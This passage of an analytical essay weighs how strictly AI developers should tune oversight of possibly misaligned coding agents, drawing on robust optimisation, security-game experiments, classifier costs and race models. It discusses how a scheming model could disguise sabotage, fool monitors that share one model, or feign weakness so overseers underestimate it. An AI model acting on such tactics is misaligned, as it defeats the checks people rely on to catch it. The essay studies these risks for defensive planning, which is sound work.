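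Developers have mostly chosen to ask people fewer questions. Anthropic's sandbox cuts permission prompts by 84%, according to Ji and colleagues, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default on every plan. In OpenAI's version, a second AI agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. The first agent found another way forward after four of the seven refusals, and only three actions still required the user.

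An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it may make the same mistake every time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes. If those are the main threats, automatic review recovers a lot of lost time, but a developer planning for the strongest attacker can't just replace human reviewers with it.

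One compromise is to reserve human review for the actions that matter most. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This keeps the number of prompts low enough for people to read them, but it protects against the strongest attacker only if serious harm can't begin with an action that looks routine.

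## How much of the cost comes from assuming the strongest attacker

In the invented example with 200 code changes, the worst-case assumption accounted for 40.5 of the 45 units of lost work. That share was so high because the company had no monitor and its realistic attacker could reach only 20 of the changes. In other settings the assumption costs a few percent, or almost nothing. The cost depends on how steeply lost work rises as a defender approaches full safety, and on how much weaker real attackers are than the strongest possible one.

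### The last step to full caution

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like deliveries and production, have measured a similar cost in problems with no attacker at all. A planner often has to commit before knowing all the numbers, such as the exact weight of each item in a shipment. *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints* (Soyster, 1973) sets every uncertain number at its worst possible value. A plan that works with those values will work whatever the true values are, but it gives up performance to guard against everything going wrong at once.

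Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner choose how many of the numbers may be at their worst at the same time. They call this number Γ. For someone packing items into a container, the plan has to satisfy

expected weight of the packed items + the Γ largest possible excesses among them ≤ capacity

If Γ is zero, the planner ignores the uncertainty. If Γ covers every item, the result is Soyster's plan.

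In their example, the planner chooses among 200 items for a container with a capacity of 4,000. The items have expected weights between 20 and 29, and each may turn out up to 10% heavier or lighter.

| Items allowed to be at their heaviest | Value packed | Loss of value | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | | about half |
| about 37 | 5,506 | 1.5% | at most 0.57% |
| all 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | none |

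Reducing the chance of overloading from about half to under 0.6% sacrifices 86 units of value. Eliminating the remaining chance sacrifices another 223 units, or 72% of the total loss.

The plan in the middle row gets so much protection for so little loss because the weights vary independently, so dozens of items are very unlikely to be at their heaviest together. An attacker who controlled the weights would make every item heavy, and the plan would fail every time. A developer therefore can't assume that a plan that rarely fails by accident will also rarely fail under attack. But the method still applies if Γ is the number of safeguards an attacker can defeat at once.

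Suppose the company runs five different monitors on every change. Each always flags sabotage unless the attacker has found a way to fool it, and each wrongly flags 5% of honest changes, independently of the others. If the attacker can fool at most two monitors, at least three will flag any sabotage, so engineers can ignore changes with fewer than three flags. The more monitors the attacker can fool, the fewer flags the company can require:

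| Monitors the attacker can fool | Flags needed for an audit | False alarms per 10,000 honest changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 226 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,262 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the last row the flags carry no information, so the company has to audit everything to be sure of catching the sabotage. Assuming the attacker can fool one more monitor multiplies the false alarms by 4 to about 40. Most of the false alarms in this example come from assuming that every monitor fails together.

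That assumption is reasonable if all five monitors are copies of one model with different instructions, since a disguise that fools one will probably fool the rest. It is less reasonable if they work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, which is a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, with classifiers that read the conversation. The errors of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers. A developer can therefore support a lower Γ with evidence about its own monitors, without guessing what the attacker wants. Real monitors' false alarms also overlap, though, so requiring several flags would save less than the table suggests.

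### Why cryptographers can afford the assumption

A cipher with an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all. About 30 more bits are enough to offset a billionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, comes in a 128-bit and a 256-bit version. The longer key requires 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, which takes the user about 40% more computation but multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸, or roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros.

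With a ratio like that, a designer gains little by studying how strong real attackers are, because the study would take more resources than the extra protection. The same holds for the parts of an oversight system that rely on cryptography. For example, if a developer signs activity logs with a secret key the agent can't reach, it can plan for a highly skilled forger with almost no extra resources.

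Ciphers have this advantage because honest users have a secret that attackers lack. Honest users of an AI agent usually have no such secret, so the monitor has to rely on differences in content. A skilled attacker can remove those differences and multiply the company's audit costs, as the audit table showed. The company has to pay for the extra audits every day, even though the attacker may need to find a good disguise only once.

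Random audits also involve a secret, but it protects the company only in proportion to the engineers' effort. Verified identity is closer to a key because a criminal would have to steal or forge it. A developer can also demand stronger proof of identity without reading more of anyone's work.

### Attackers who make mistakes

To estimate what a defender could save by planning for a weaker opponent, researchers need a model of how weaker opponents choose. The most common one in this field is quantal response. In the version that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) use in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, the probability that an attacker chooses option i is

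qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from option i, and the sum is over all options. The parameter λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the better options. When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows without limit, the attacker becomes the strongest possible one.

Suppose one target is worth 3 to the attacker and another is worth 1. The better target's share is then 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)):

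| λ | Chooses the better target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

In the model, an attacker makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose a little. If the targets were worth 3 and 2.9, an attacker with a λ of 1 would choose the worse one almost half the time. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ estimated in one game is of little use in a game with a different payoff scale.

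To see what this is worth to a defender, suppose she has one guard for both targets and loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard spends a share x of the time at the better target, an attack there is worth 3(1 − x) on average and an attack on the other is worth x. Against the strongest attacker she should make the two equal, which puts the guard at the better target 75% of the time and limits her average loss to 0.75. Against an attacker with a λ of 1, she does best to raise this to about 88%:

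| Guard's time at the better target | Loss to the strongest attacker | Loss to an attacker with a λ of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.69 |

When the guard is at the better target 88% of the time, that target is worth only 0.36 to the attacker, while the other is worth 0.88. The error-prone attacker still chooses the well-guarded target 37% of the time, which helps the defender. Compared with planning for the strongest attacker, she gains 0.06 if she is right about the attacker and loses 0.13 if it is the strongest. Guarding this way is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of facing the strongest attacker is below about one in three.

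The defender can also take her saving as guard time. To keep her average loss at 0.75 against the attacker with a λ of 1, she needs only about 91.5% of a full-time guard. Assuming the strongest attacker therefore uses up about 8.5% of the guard's time unnecessarily, far less than in the auditing example. An attacker who chooses the better of two options 88% of the time is already fairly capable, so a defender saves little by planning for it instead of the strongest one.

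### The airport experiments

Researchers have tested such plans on people in a game based on Los Angeles International Airport, with eight treasure gates representing its eight terminals. Three guards protected three of the gates, and the player acted as the attacker. For each gate, players saw the probability that it was guarded, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. In one game, gate 1 had a guard 59% of the time and offered a reward of 8 against a penalty of 3, so choosing it was worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average. Players also saw the defender's payoff for each outcome, and they received small cash bonuses based on their scores.

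The plan for a perfectly rational opponent assumes that the player will pick the gate with the highest average payoff. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption on 218 people over 2,960 games in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. Airport police were already using software built on it. A plan that allowed for errors in people's choices and in their sense of probability earned the defender significantly more. In some cases, even simple baselines did better than the plan for a rational opponent, including one that placed guards uniformly at random.

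Yang and colleagues then tested plans based on quantal response. They used seven sets of payoffs, with ten guard plans for each, and at least 80 people played each game. In six of the seven sets, the quantal-response plans earned significantly more than the plan for a rational opponent, and in all seven they earned significantly more than maximin, the plan with the best guaranteed result.

The plan for a rational opponent lost because people often chose gates that it left exposed. Players made the perfectly rational choice only about a third of the time, though that is much better than the one in eight expected from guessing. Some mistakes were large. One gate offered players a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so two plans that allowed only for small mistakes guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points each time a player entered it while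 it was unguarded.

These results are consistent with the earlier argument that a defense that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against every weaker one. That guarantee comes from maximin planning, which assumes a purely hostile opponent. A plan made for a rational opponent can leave a target undefended because no rational opponent would want it. An AI developer who assumes that the attacker cares only about causing a catastrophe is planning as a maximin defender does.

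For that developer, the relevant finding is that maximin earned less on average than the quantal-response plans, which assume weaker opponents, but generally had the best worst case. The quantal-response plans sometimes lost more heavily to particular players. A company might accept that risk for a better average when dealing with fraud or vandalism, where it can absorb an occasional large loss. It has much less reason to do so where one bad outcome could be a catastrophe.

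### A plan that needs no model of the attacker

A third approach is to limit the damage from mistakes without predicting which ones people will make. Pita, John and colleagues developed a method of this kind called MATCH and described it in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. MATCH looks for the plan that is best against a rational attacker, subject to a limit on what happens if the attacker chooses some other gate j:

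defender's extra loss at gate j ≤ β × attacker's own loss from choosing j

With β at 1, if the attacker loses two points by making a mistake, the defender can lose at most two points more than she expected. With β at zero, the plan gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin. With a very large β, the limit has no effect and the defender gets the plan for a rational opponent. She can therefore use β to choose a level of caution between the two, much as someone packing a container can use Γ.

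Pita and colleagues tested MATCH with 363 people, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings. With β left at 1, it did as well as or better than the quantal-response plan in over 90% of the settings. In *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) describe a follow-up test that gave quantal response a better chance by re-estimating λ from the players' data for each of 15 settings in which MATCH had clearly won. MATCH still did better, even though it used no information about the players' habits.

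The model may have been the wrong one. Quantal response assumes that people compare average payoffs, which requires them to multiply each prize by its probability. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, assumed instead that people add up what they see on the screen, with a weight for each item:

perceived value = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

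The penalty is negative, so a larger penalty makes a gate less attractive. The weights came from only 33 people playing ten games. Even so, the new model's predictions were statistically consistent with the players' choices in 51 of 100 test settings, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared a plan based on this model with MATCH in 22 settings for each of four groups of games. In the whole study, 547 people played 11,102 games.

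| Players and game | Fitted model significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Planning for realistic opponents helped once the researchers had a good description of them. The advantage shrank when the players or the game changed, but in the larger game it recovered after the researchers fitted new weights to 388 more choices. MATCH also improved when the researchers gave it the new description of how people judge gates and tuned β, which reduced the fitted model's lead among online workers to five settings against three. The researchers chose settings in which the competing plans differed, so the average benefit across all settings would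 be smaller than these counts suggest.

The experts were serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their play was only slightly closer to perfect rationality than the online workers', with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. In the example with targets worth 3 and 1, they would choose the better target 86% of the time instead of 82%. The plan for a perfectly rational opponent still earned less against them than the plan based on the fitted model in all 22 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

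MATCH held up better against the experts than against the workers, perhaps because the fitted model used weights learned from online workers. But only 27 experts played each game, compared with at least 45 workers, so the smaller sample may explain some of the extra draws. The researchers had too little access to the experts to test a plan fitted to them.

These experiments are some of the best direct evidence that planning for perfect opponents wastes protection, but they don't show how an AI system would choose. Different people make different mistakes, so a model fitted to their behavior has a range of choices to predict. Many copies of one AI model might all make the same choice, in which case a plan fitted to earlier behavior would always work until a new version chose differently, and would then always fail. The players also had no reason to hide their habits, because their bonuses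 depended only on the games they were playing.

### Pretending to be weak

An attacker that knows the defender is learning from its behavior can deliberately mislead the defender. In the example with two targets, suppose the defender first splits the guard's time equally and watches the attacks. The better target is worth 1.5 to the attacker and the other 0.5. The strongest attacker would normally always choose the better one. To pass for an attacker with a λ of 1, it has to choose the worse one 27% of the time, which lowers its average payoff per attack by 0.27.

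The defender then guards the better target 88% of the time, and the attacker takes 0.88 from the other target instead of the 0.75 a cautious plan would have allowed. The extra 0.13 per attack makes the pretense worthwhile if there are slightly more than two later attacks for each early one. An attacker planning a single catastrophe might find it worthwhile much sooner, because the later gain would far exceed anything it gave up.

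Butler, Nguyen and Sinha study this problem in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*. In their model, the defender estimates one λ from the attacks of a whole population of attackers, such as the poachers in a wildlife park, where rangers can't tell whose traps they have found. Most of the attackers make ordinary mistakes, but one is perfectly rational and carries out misleading attacks so that the defender learns the wrong λ.

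Butler and colleagues show that the deceiver can push the defender's estimate of λ anywhere within a certain range but not outside it. The defender can therefore work backward from the λ she has learned to the range of true values that could have produced it. She then chooses the plan that does best against the worst λ in that range, while also allowing for the rational attacker. If each side's gain is the other's loss, the worst λ is the highest one. A developer facing an attacker that wants only a catastrophe would therefore plan for the highest λ in its estimated range.

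In simulated games that gave the defender 250 ordinary attacks to learn from, her payoff fell steeply as the share of misleading attacks rose if she ignored the deception. With this correction, it fell much more gradually. But the method assumes that she knows what the attackers value and what share of the attacks is deceptive, and a developer may not know either.

An attacker can also pretend to want something different. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) consider a defender who tries to learn what the attacker values from its choices. They find that an untruthful attacker normally leads the defender to the maximin plan, which she could have worked out without learning anything. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the attacker's best deception in these games is to act as if its gain were exactly the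 defender's loss, although this doesn't hold for leader-and-follower games in general.

An attacker who pretends to be weak can therefore do more harm than one who pretends to be hostile. A defender fooled by pretended hostility loses the savings she hoped for but keeps the protection of the worst-case plan. If she is fooled by pretended weakness, she can end up with less protection, as in the example where her loss rose from 0.75 to 0.88. A developer that wants to relax the worst-case assumption therefore has to be especially careful with evidence that an attacker lacks skill.

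Gan and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. The defender commits in advance to a policy for responding to whatever she learns, and designs it to account for possible lies. In their tests, such policies gave her significantly better results than ignoring the deception.

### Where the missing attacks go

The theory of feigned weakness describes what a clever attacker could do, but most computer users have never faced one. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users go unharmed each year even though so many ignore security advice. If attackers always found the weakest point, as the traditional view assumes, far more people would lose money.

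They explain that an attacker who goes after users in bulk has to make a profit on the whole effort, not just on the easiest victims. Someone who knows your dog's name might get into your bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If each name takes a dollar's worth of work to learn, and one name in a thousand opens an account holding 500 dollars, the attacker spends a million dollars to steal half a million. Looking for the thousand users with this serious weakness would lose money.

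The same economics give ordinary criminals little reason to feign weakness. A fraudster who spent months making clumsy attempts so that a company would underestimate attackers would do all the work and share the benefit with every rival. One criminal among thousands also contributes too little data to shift the company's estimate much. For human misuse of a public AI service, past attacks are therefore fairly trustworthy evidence of how skilled most attackers are. They are weaker evidence about the rare attacker who wants one great success more than a steady profit, because averages over a large population can easily miss that person. The calculation also changes if AI cuts the cost of learning a name from a dollar to a cent.

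A misaligned coding agent reverses the most important of these conditions. All the company's observations of the agent's behavior come from the same model, so a deceptive model controls all the data. In the terms of Butler and colleagues, there are no honest attacks to limit the deceiver's influence. The model also keeps the whole benefit of any deception, because the copies that act later may share its goals.

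The objection assumes a lot of the agent, which has to recognize when the company is learning about it and give up some opportunities for the sake of later ones, consistently across many separate tasks. Someone who doubts that current models can do this will doubt that their apparent weakness is an act. But the company can't settle the question by watching the agent do badly, because it would see the same thing whether the agent was weak or pretending to be. It needs evidence that the agent can't easily shape, such as the limits of the agent's tools or whether its copies can communicate.

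### Cheaper protection under the same assumption

A developer can also reduce the cost by improving its tools, while still assuming the strongest attacker. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

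*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal figures for three versions of the system. Anthropic tuned an early prototype to be as hard to defeat as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. An improved version with the same broad coverage refused about 1.74%. The version in the headline results covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 additional refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

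A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported on a new generation. They rebuilt the older design for comparison and measured each new system's computing cost against it:

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
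| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading questions and answers together gave better protection but at first increased the computing needed by half. Most of the later savings came from a two-stage check like the one in Opus 5. In the final system, a probe that takes almost no computing to run passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Newer underlying models and more efficient software also helped. By Anthropic's measurements, the savings didn't weaken protection, since testers found serious weaknesses less often in the final system than in the older one.

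Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but this comparison needs some care. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to a different model, in a trial where the classifiers judged requests without affecting the answers. The rebuilt older design refused 0.073%, so the drop from that is only about a third. However, the final system covers all four kinds of weapons, while the 2025 system behind the 0.38% figure covered only one. The broader 2025 version refused 1.74%, and the drop from that is much larger than 87%.

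The computing figures also have different baselines. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction from the intermediate system, which used 50% more compute than the older design. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4, whereas the earlier 23.7% was for guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. Still, a 29-fold reduction from 23.7% would leave about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

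Whichever comparison is fairest, planning for determined attackers clearly didn't require most of the prototype's 44%. Crude tools and strict thresholds caused it, and Anthropic removed nearly all of it within about a year while still testing against people paid to break the system. This may not hold for every subject. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to nerve agents, but much legitimate programming resembles hacking, and the broader safeguards on Fable 5 interrupted far more work even after Anthropic had improved them.

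A developer can use a better detector either to flag fewer honest users or to catch better-disguised attackers. On the bell-curve model, reducing false positives from 0.38% to 0.05% at the same catch rate takes about 0.6 standard deviations of extra separation. With the same improvement, the developer could instead keep the false positive rate at 0.38% and maintain the catch rate against attackers whose disguises lower their scores by another 0.6 standard deviations.

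Improving a monitor always reduces the total reviewer hours, but while the monitor is still mediocre, it can increase the extra hours that come from assuming the strongest attacker. Suppose a company's monitor has a separation of 2 standard deviations against the realistic attacker and zero against the strongest. By the figures in the audit table, planning for the strongest attacker takes 792 reviewer hours a day instead of 301, a difference of 491. If a better monitor adds one standard deviation against both, the totals fall to 617 and 73, but the difference grows to 544. With another such improvement, the totals fall to 301 and 8, and the difference shrinks to 293.

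## How developers decide how much protection to pay for

A protocol protects nobody if the developer decides not to run it. If planning for the strongest attacker costs too much, demanding it could leave a developer with less protection than a more modest demand would have. This argument has four premises:

1. A developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety.
2. A protocol tuned for the strongest attacker costs more than that.
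3. Faced with that cost, the developer weakens or drops its protection instead of delaying the system or finding cheaper protection.
4. The developer would have adopted a protocol tuned for a realistic attacker.

Suppose the company with the coding agent will give up at most 20 of the agent's 200 units of daily work. Tuning oversight for the strongest attacker would mean losing 45 units, so the company runs no oversight. It could have had 90% safety against the realistic attacker by giving up only 4.5 units.

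The company can't afford the 180 audits a day that the strict standard requires, but its limit of 20 units still pays for 80. If engineers audit 18 of the 20 network changes and 62 of the other 180 changes, safety is still 90% against the realistic attacker and reaches 34% against the strongest.

### How likely adoption has to be

Suppose protocol A stops 95% of attacks, and protocol B stops 80% but costs less. The saving can be large. On the bell-curve model with a separation of 3, a 95% catch rate takes 73 reviewer hours a day and an 80% rate takes 13. A regulator or a group of employees can demand one of the two. The developer would adopt B with a probability of 90%, and if it refuses, it runs no protection at all. Demanding B therefore stops 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, of attacks on average. If the developer would adopt A with probability a, demanding A does better when

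a > 0.72/0.95 ≈ 0.76

The threshold is lower if a refusal still leaves some protection. If a developer that rejects either protocol uses its own instead, and that one stops half of attacks, A needs only a 60% chance of adoption. If the regulator can ask for B after the developer has refused A, with the same 90% chance of success, asking for A first is never worse than asking only for B.

The answer also changes if B's 80% holds only against weak attackers. Suppose B stops just 10% of attacks by strong ones, while A stops 95% of everyone's:

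| Share of expected harm from strong attackers | Harm that B prevents, if adopted | Chance of adoption that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 76% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 59% |
| 50% | 45% | 43% |
| 100% | 10% | 9% |

The first column counts harm because a few strong attackers can matter more than many weak ones. If they make one attack in ten but each of their attacks does ten times as much damage, they account for just over half of the harm, and demanding A makes sense if the developer has at least a 41% chance of agreeing. On these numbers, someone who mainly fears a capable, misaligned agent should demand A even if the developer will probably refuse, while someone who mainly fears ordinary misuse should demand B unless the developer is quite likely to agree to A. Including the work lost to each protocol, which the calculation ignores, would strengthen the case for B.

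### When developers behave as if they had a safety budget

The argument assumes that a developer will give up usefulness for safety, up to some limit. Redwood Research thinks this describes two situations well and a third poorly.

In one situation, the developer shares the beliefs and values of the people who want more safety but is in a hurry. For example, it may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. It chooses whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness it gives up. If the strictest oversight gave up too much, it would choose B, or a mixture like the 80 audits above, rather than abandon oversight. Demanding the strictest version would therefore do little harm and probably little good. If extra speed matters less to a developer that is already far ahead, a larger lead will also make it give up more usefulness for safety. Redwood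 Research cautions that this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to rivals.

In the other situation that fits, the developer cares much less about the risk, but people who do care have some power over the developer, such as valuable employees who can threaten to quit. In the simplest case, the developer agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost and lets the employees choose, so they pick the changes they think will improve safety most. The danger of backfiring is greatest here, because the limit is real and the developer has little interest in safety beyond it. If employees insist on A when they only have enough influence to get B, they may get neither.

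The budget model fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or staff with other priorities. The developer then tries to satisfy them, which may have little to do with reducing the actual risk. It may adopt an expensive protocol because voters understand it, and ignore a cheap, effective one that nobody asked for. Redwood Research warns that much of the effort can go into "safety theater," and thinks this kind of pressure may matter more than simple bargaining. If so, a protocol's cost isn't enough to predict whether a developer will adopt it.

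A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory make the budget model apply again, since each developer would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Redwood Research doubts that such a law would work. It expects the true risk to be so high that governments that recognized it would do something much more drastic than set a cap, so an official finding that a developer was under the cap would probably be wrong.

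Even where the budget model applies, a developer may be able to afford the strictest protocol, as Anthropic eventually could for its weapons classifiers. The argument that strict tuning backfires is much stronger for auditing a coding agent than for these classifiers.

### What employees do with rules they can't follow

Research on office security gives some support to the premise that developers weaken or drop costly protection. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large organizations about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort of following a rule against the benefit to themselves and their employer. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a certain point, after which they comply less.

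The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort and accumulates over tasks such as managing passwords and installing updates. This casts doubt on the premise that the developer would have adopted the cheaper protocol. Engineers who already deal with ten safeguards may resist an eleventh, even if it takes little time.

Employees who stop following a security rule may still try to protect the company. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed 118 interviews at a multinational company. Of those interviewed, 108 said they took steps to protect sensitive information. But 47 described security rules that slowed their work, and 43 had found unofficial ways around security measures that blocked it. Thirteen mentioned colleagues sharing login details because new accounts took so long to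 set up. In one case, a new team member got access about four months late, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues call the substitutes that employees invent "shadow security." For example, one employee broke the rules by copying files to an unencrypted memory stick, but deleted them afterward. Managers often went along with such practices because they valued productivity too. This supports the claim that people weaken protection they find too burdensome, but not that they drop it altogether. Shadow security corresponds to the homemade protocol in the adoption example. The 50% assumed there could be far too generous, since employees don't know all the risks, and security staff usually can't see the substitutes and so can't correct them.

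Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible choice. Advice is worth following only if

cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, so even advice that prevented every attack would save time only if following it took less than a second a day. Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. At the time, phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing.

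Herley blames this partly on worst-case thinking. Security experts describe the harm to a victim, while users respond to the average harm, which for phishing is about 270 times smaller. An AI developer that planned for the strongest attacker in every minor task could make the same mistake.

For a catastrophe, however, the harm may be so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies great effort. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a strict protocol costs a developer an extra $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol is worth the money if a catastrophe would do more than $50 billion of damage. But a developer that would itself lose only $20 billion has a financial reason to refuse, even if everyone else would lose $1 trillion. Its refusal would be rational in Herley's sense,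 but that wouldn't mean the protocol was too strict.

### From employees to companies

Unlike an employee, a company can hire reviewers, pay engineers to build a better monitor or postpone a release. It can also calculate costs that an employee only feels. Pollution control is a closer comparison, because companies decide whether to obey expensive rules that mostly protect other people.

In the standard model, which Heyes (1998) sets out in *Making Things Stick*, a company obeys a rule only if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty, much like the deterrence threshold for attackers. Real companies seem to obey more often than this predicts. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, reports that the median administrative fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1995 was only $5,000 to $10,000. Yet an earlier study had found 75% compliance among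 pulp and paper mills. Cohen's possible explanations include concern for reputation, a belief that obeying is right, and fear of closer inspection after a violation. Bad data may also explain part of the gap. Heyes notes that official figures count a company as compliant if inspectors haven't caught it, so fewer inspections can make compliance appear to rise.

Strict rules for companies can still backfire. Cohen cites an estimate that banning the disposal of used oil and requiring recycling or reuse would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal.

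Economists have disagreed about what a regulator with too few inspectors should do. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised setting a less strict standard in most circumstances, assuming that the penalty was a lump sum, the same for any violation. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that their advice depends on that assumption.

Suppose the developer whose monitor has a separation of 3 faces a fixed penalty, equivalent to 50 reviewer hours a day, for missing the required catch rate. It will spend 13 hours to meet an 80% standard, but not 73 hours to meet a 95% standard. Under the 95% standard it has no reason to audit at all, because it will incur the full penalty anyway. If the penalty is instead four hours for each percentage point of shortfall, the developer facing the 95% standard keeps auditing until raising the catch rate by another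 point would take more than four hours, which happens at a catch rate of about 90%.

| Required catch rate | Actual catch rate, lump-sum penalty | Actual catch rate, penalty per point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | about 90% |

The stricter standard destroys protection under the first penalty but improves it under the second. Jones found that the penalties in recent US environmental laws were closer to the second kind, and concluded that agencies short of resources should compensate with stricter standards. A developer's reaction to a strict oversight standard may likewise depend on whether the developer gets credit for coming close to meeting it.

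### Competitors and the price of caution

How much usefulness a developer will give up also depends on its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, runs from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

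s = µ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose full safety.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The leading team is therefore less careful when the race is close. In the example with two teams and full enmity, publishing capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

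*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about openness. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader can do better by pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The older model gives a different result about openness largely because its teams choose only once, so they can use a rival's position to decide how hard to race but can't respond to its later moves.

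If restraint binds every developer, nobody loses ground by accepting it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates how much this could matter with a scenario of three labs. If the labs race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only partway. If the labs keep racing but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance falls only to 54%. Gan took the key inputs from another group's scenario and doesn't offer them as forecasts, so the ordering of the policies is more informative than the percentages.

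Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. Its audits could reduce risk, but the accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster. A protocol that delays work would hurt a lab's competitive position as much as it would without the accord.

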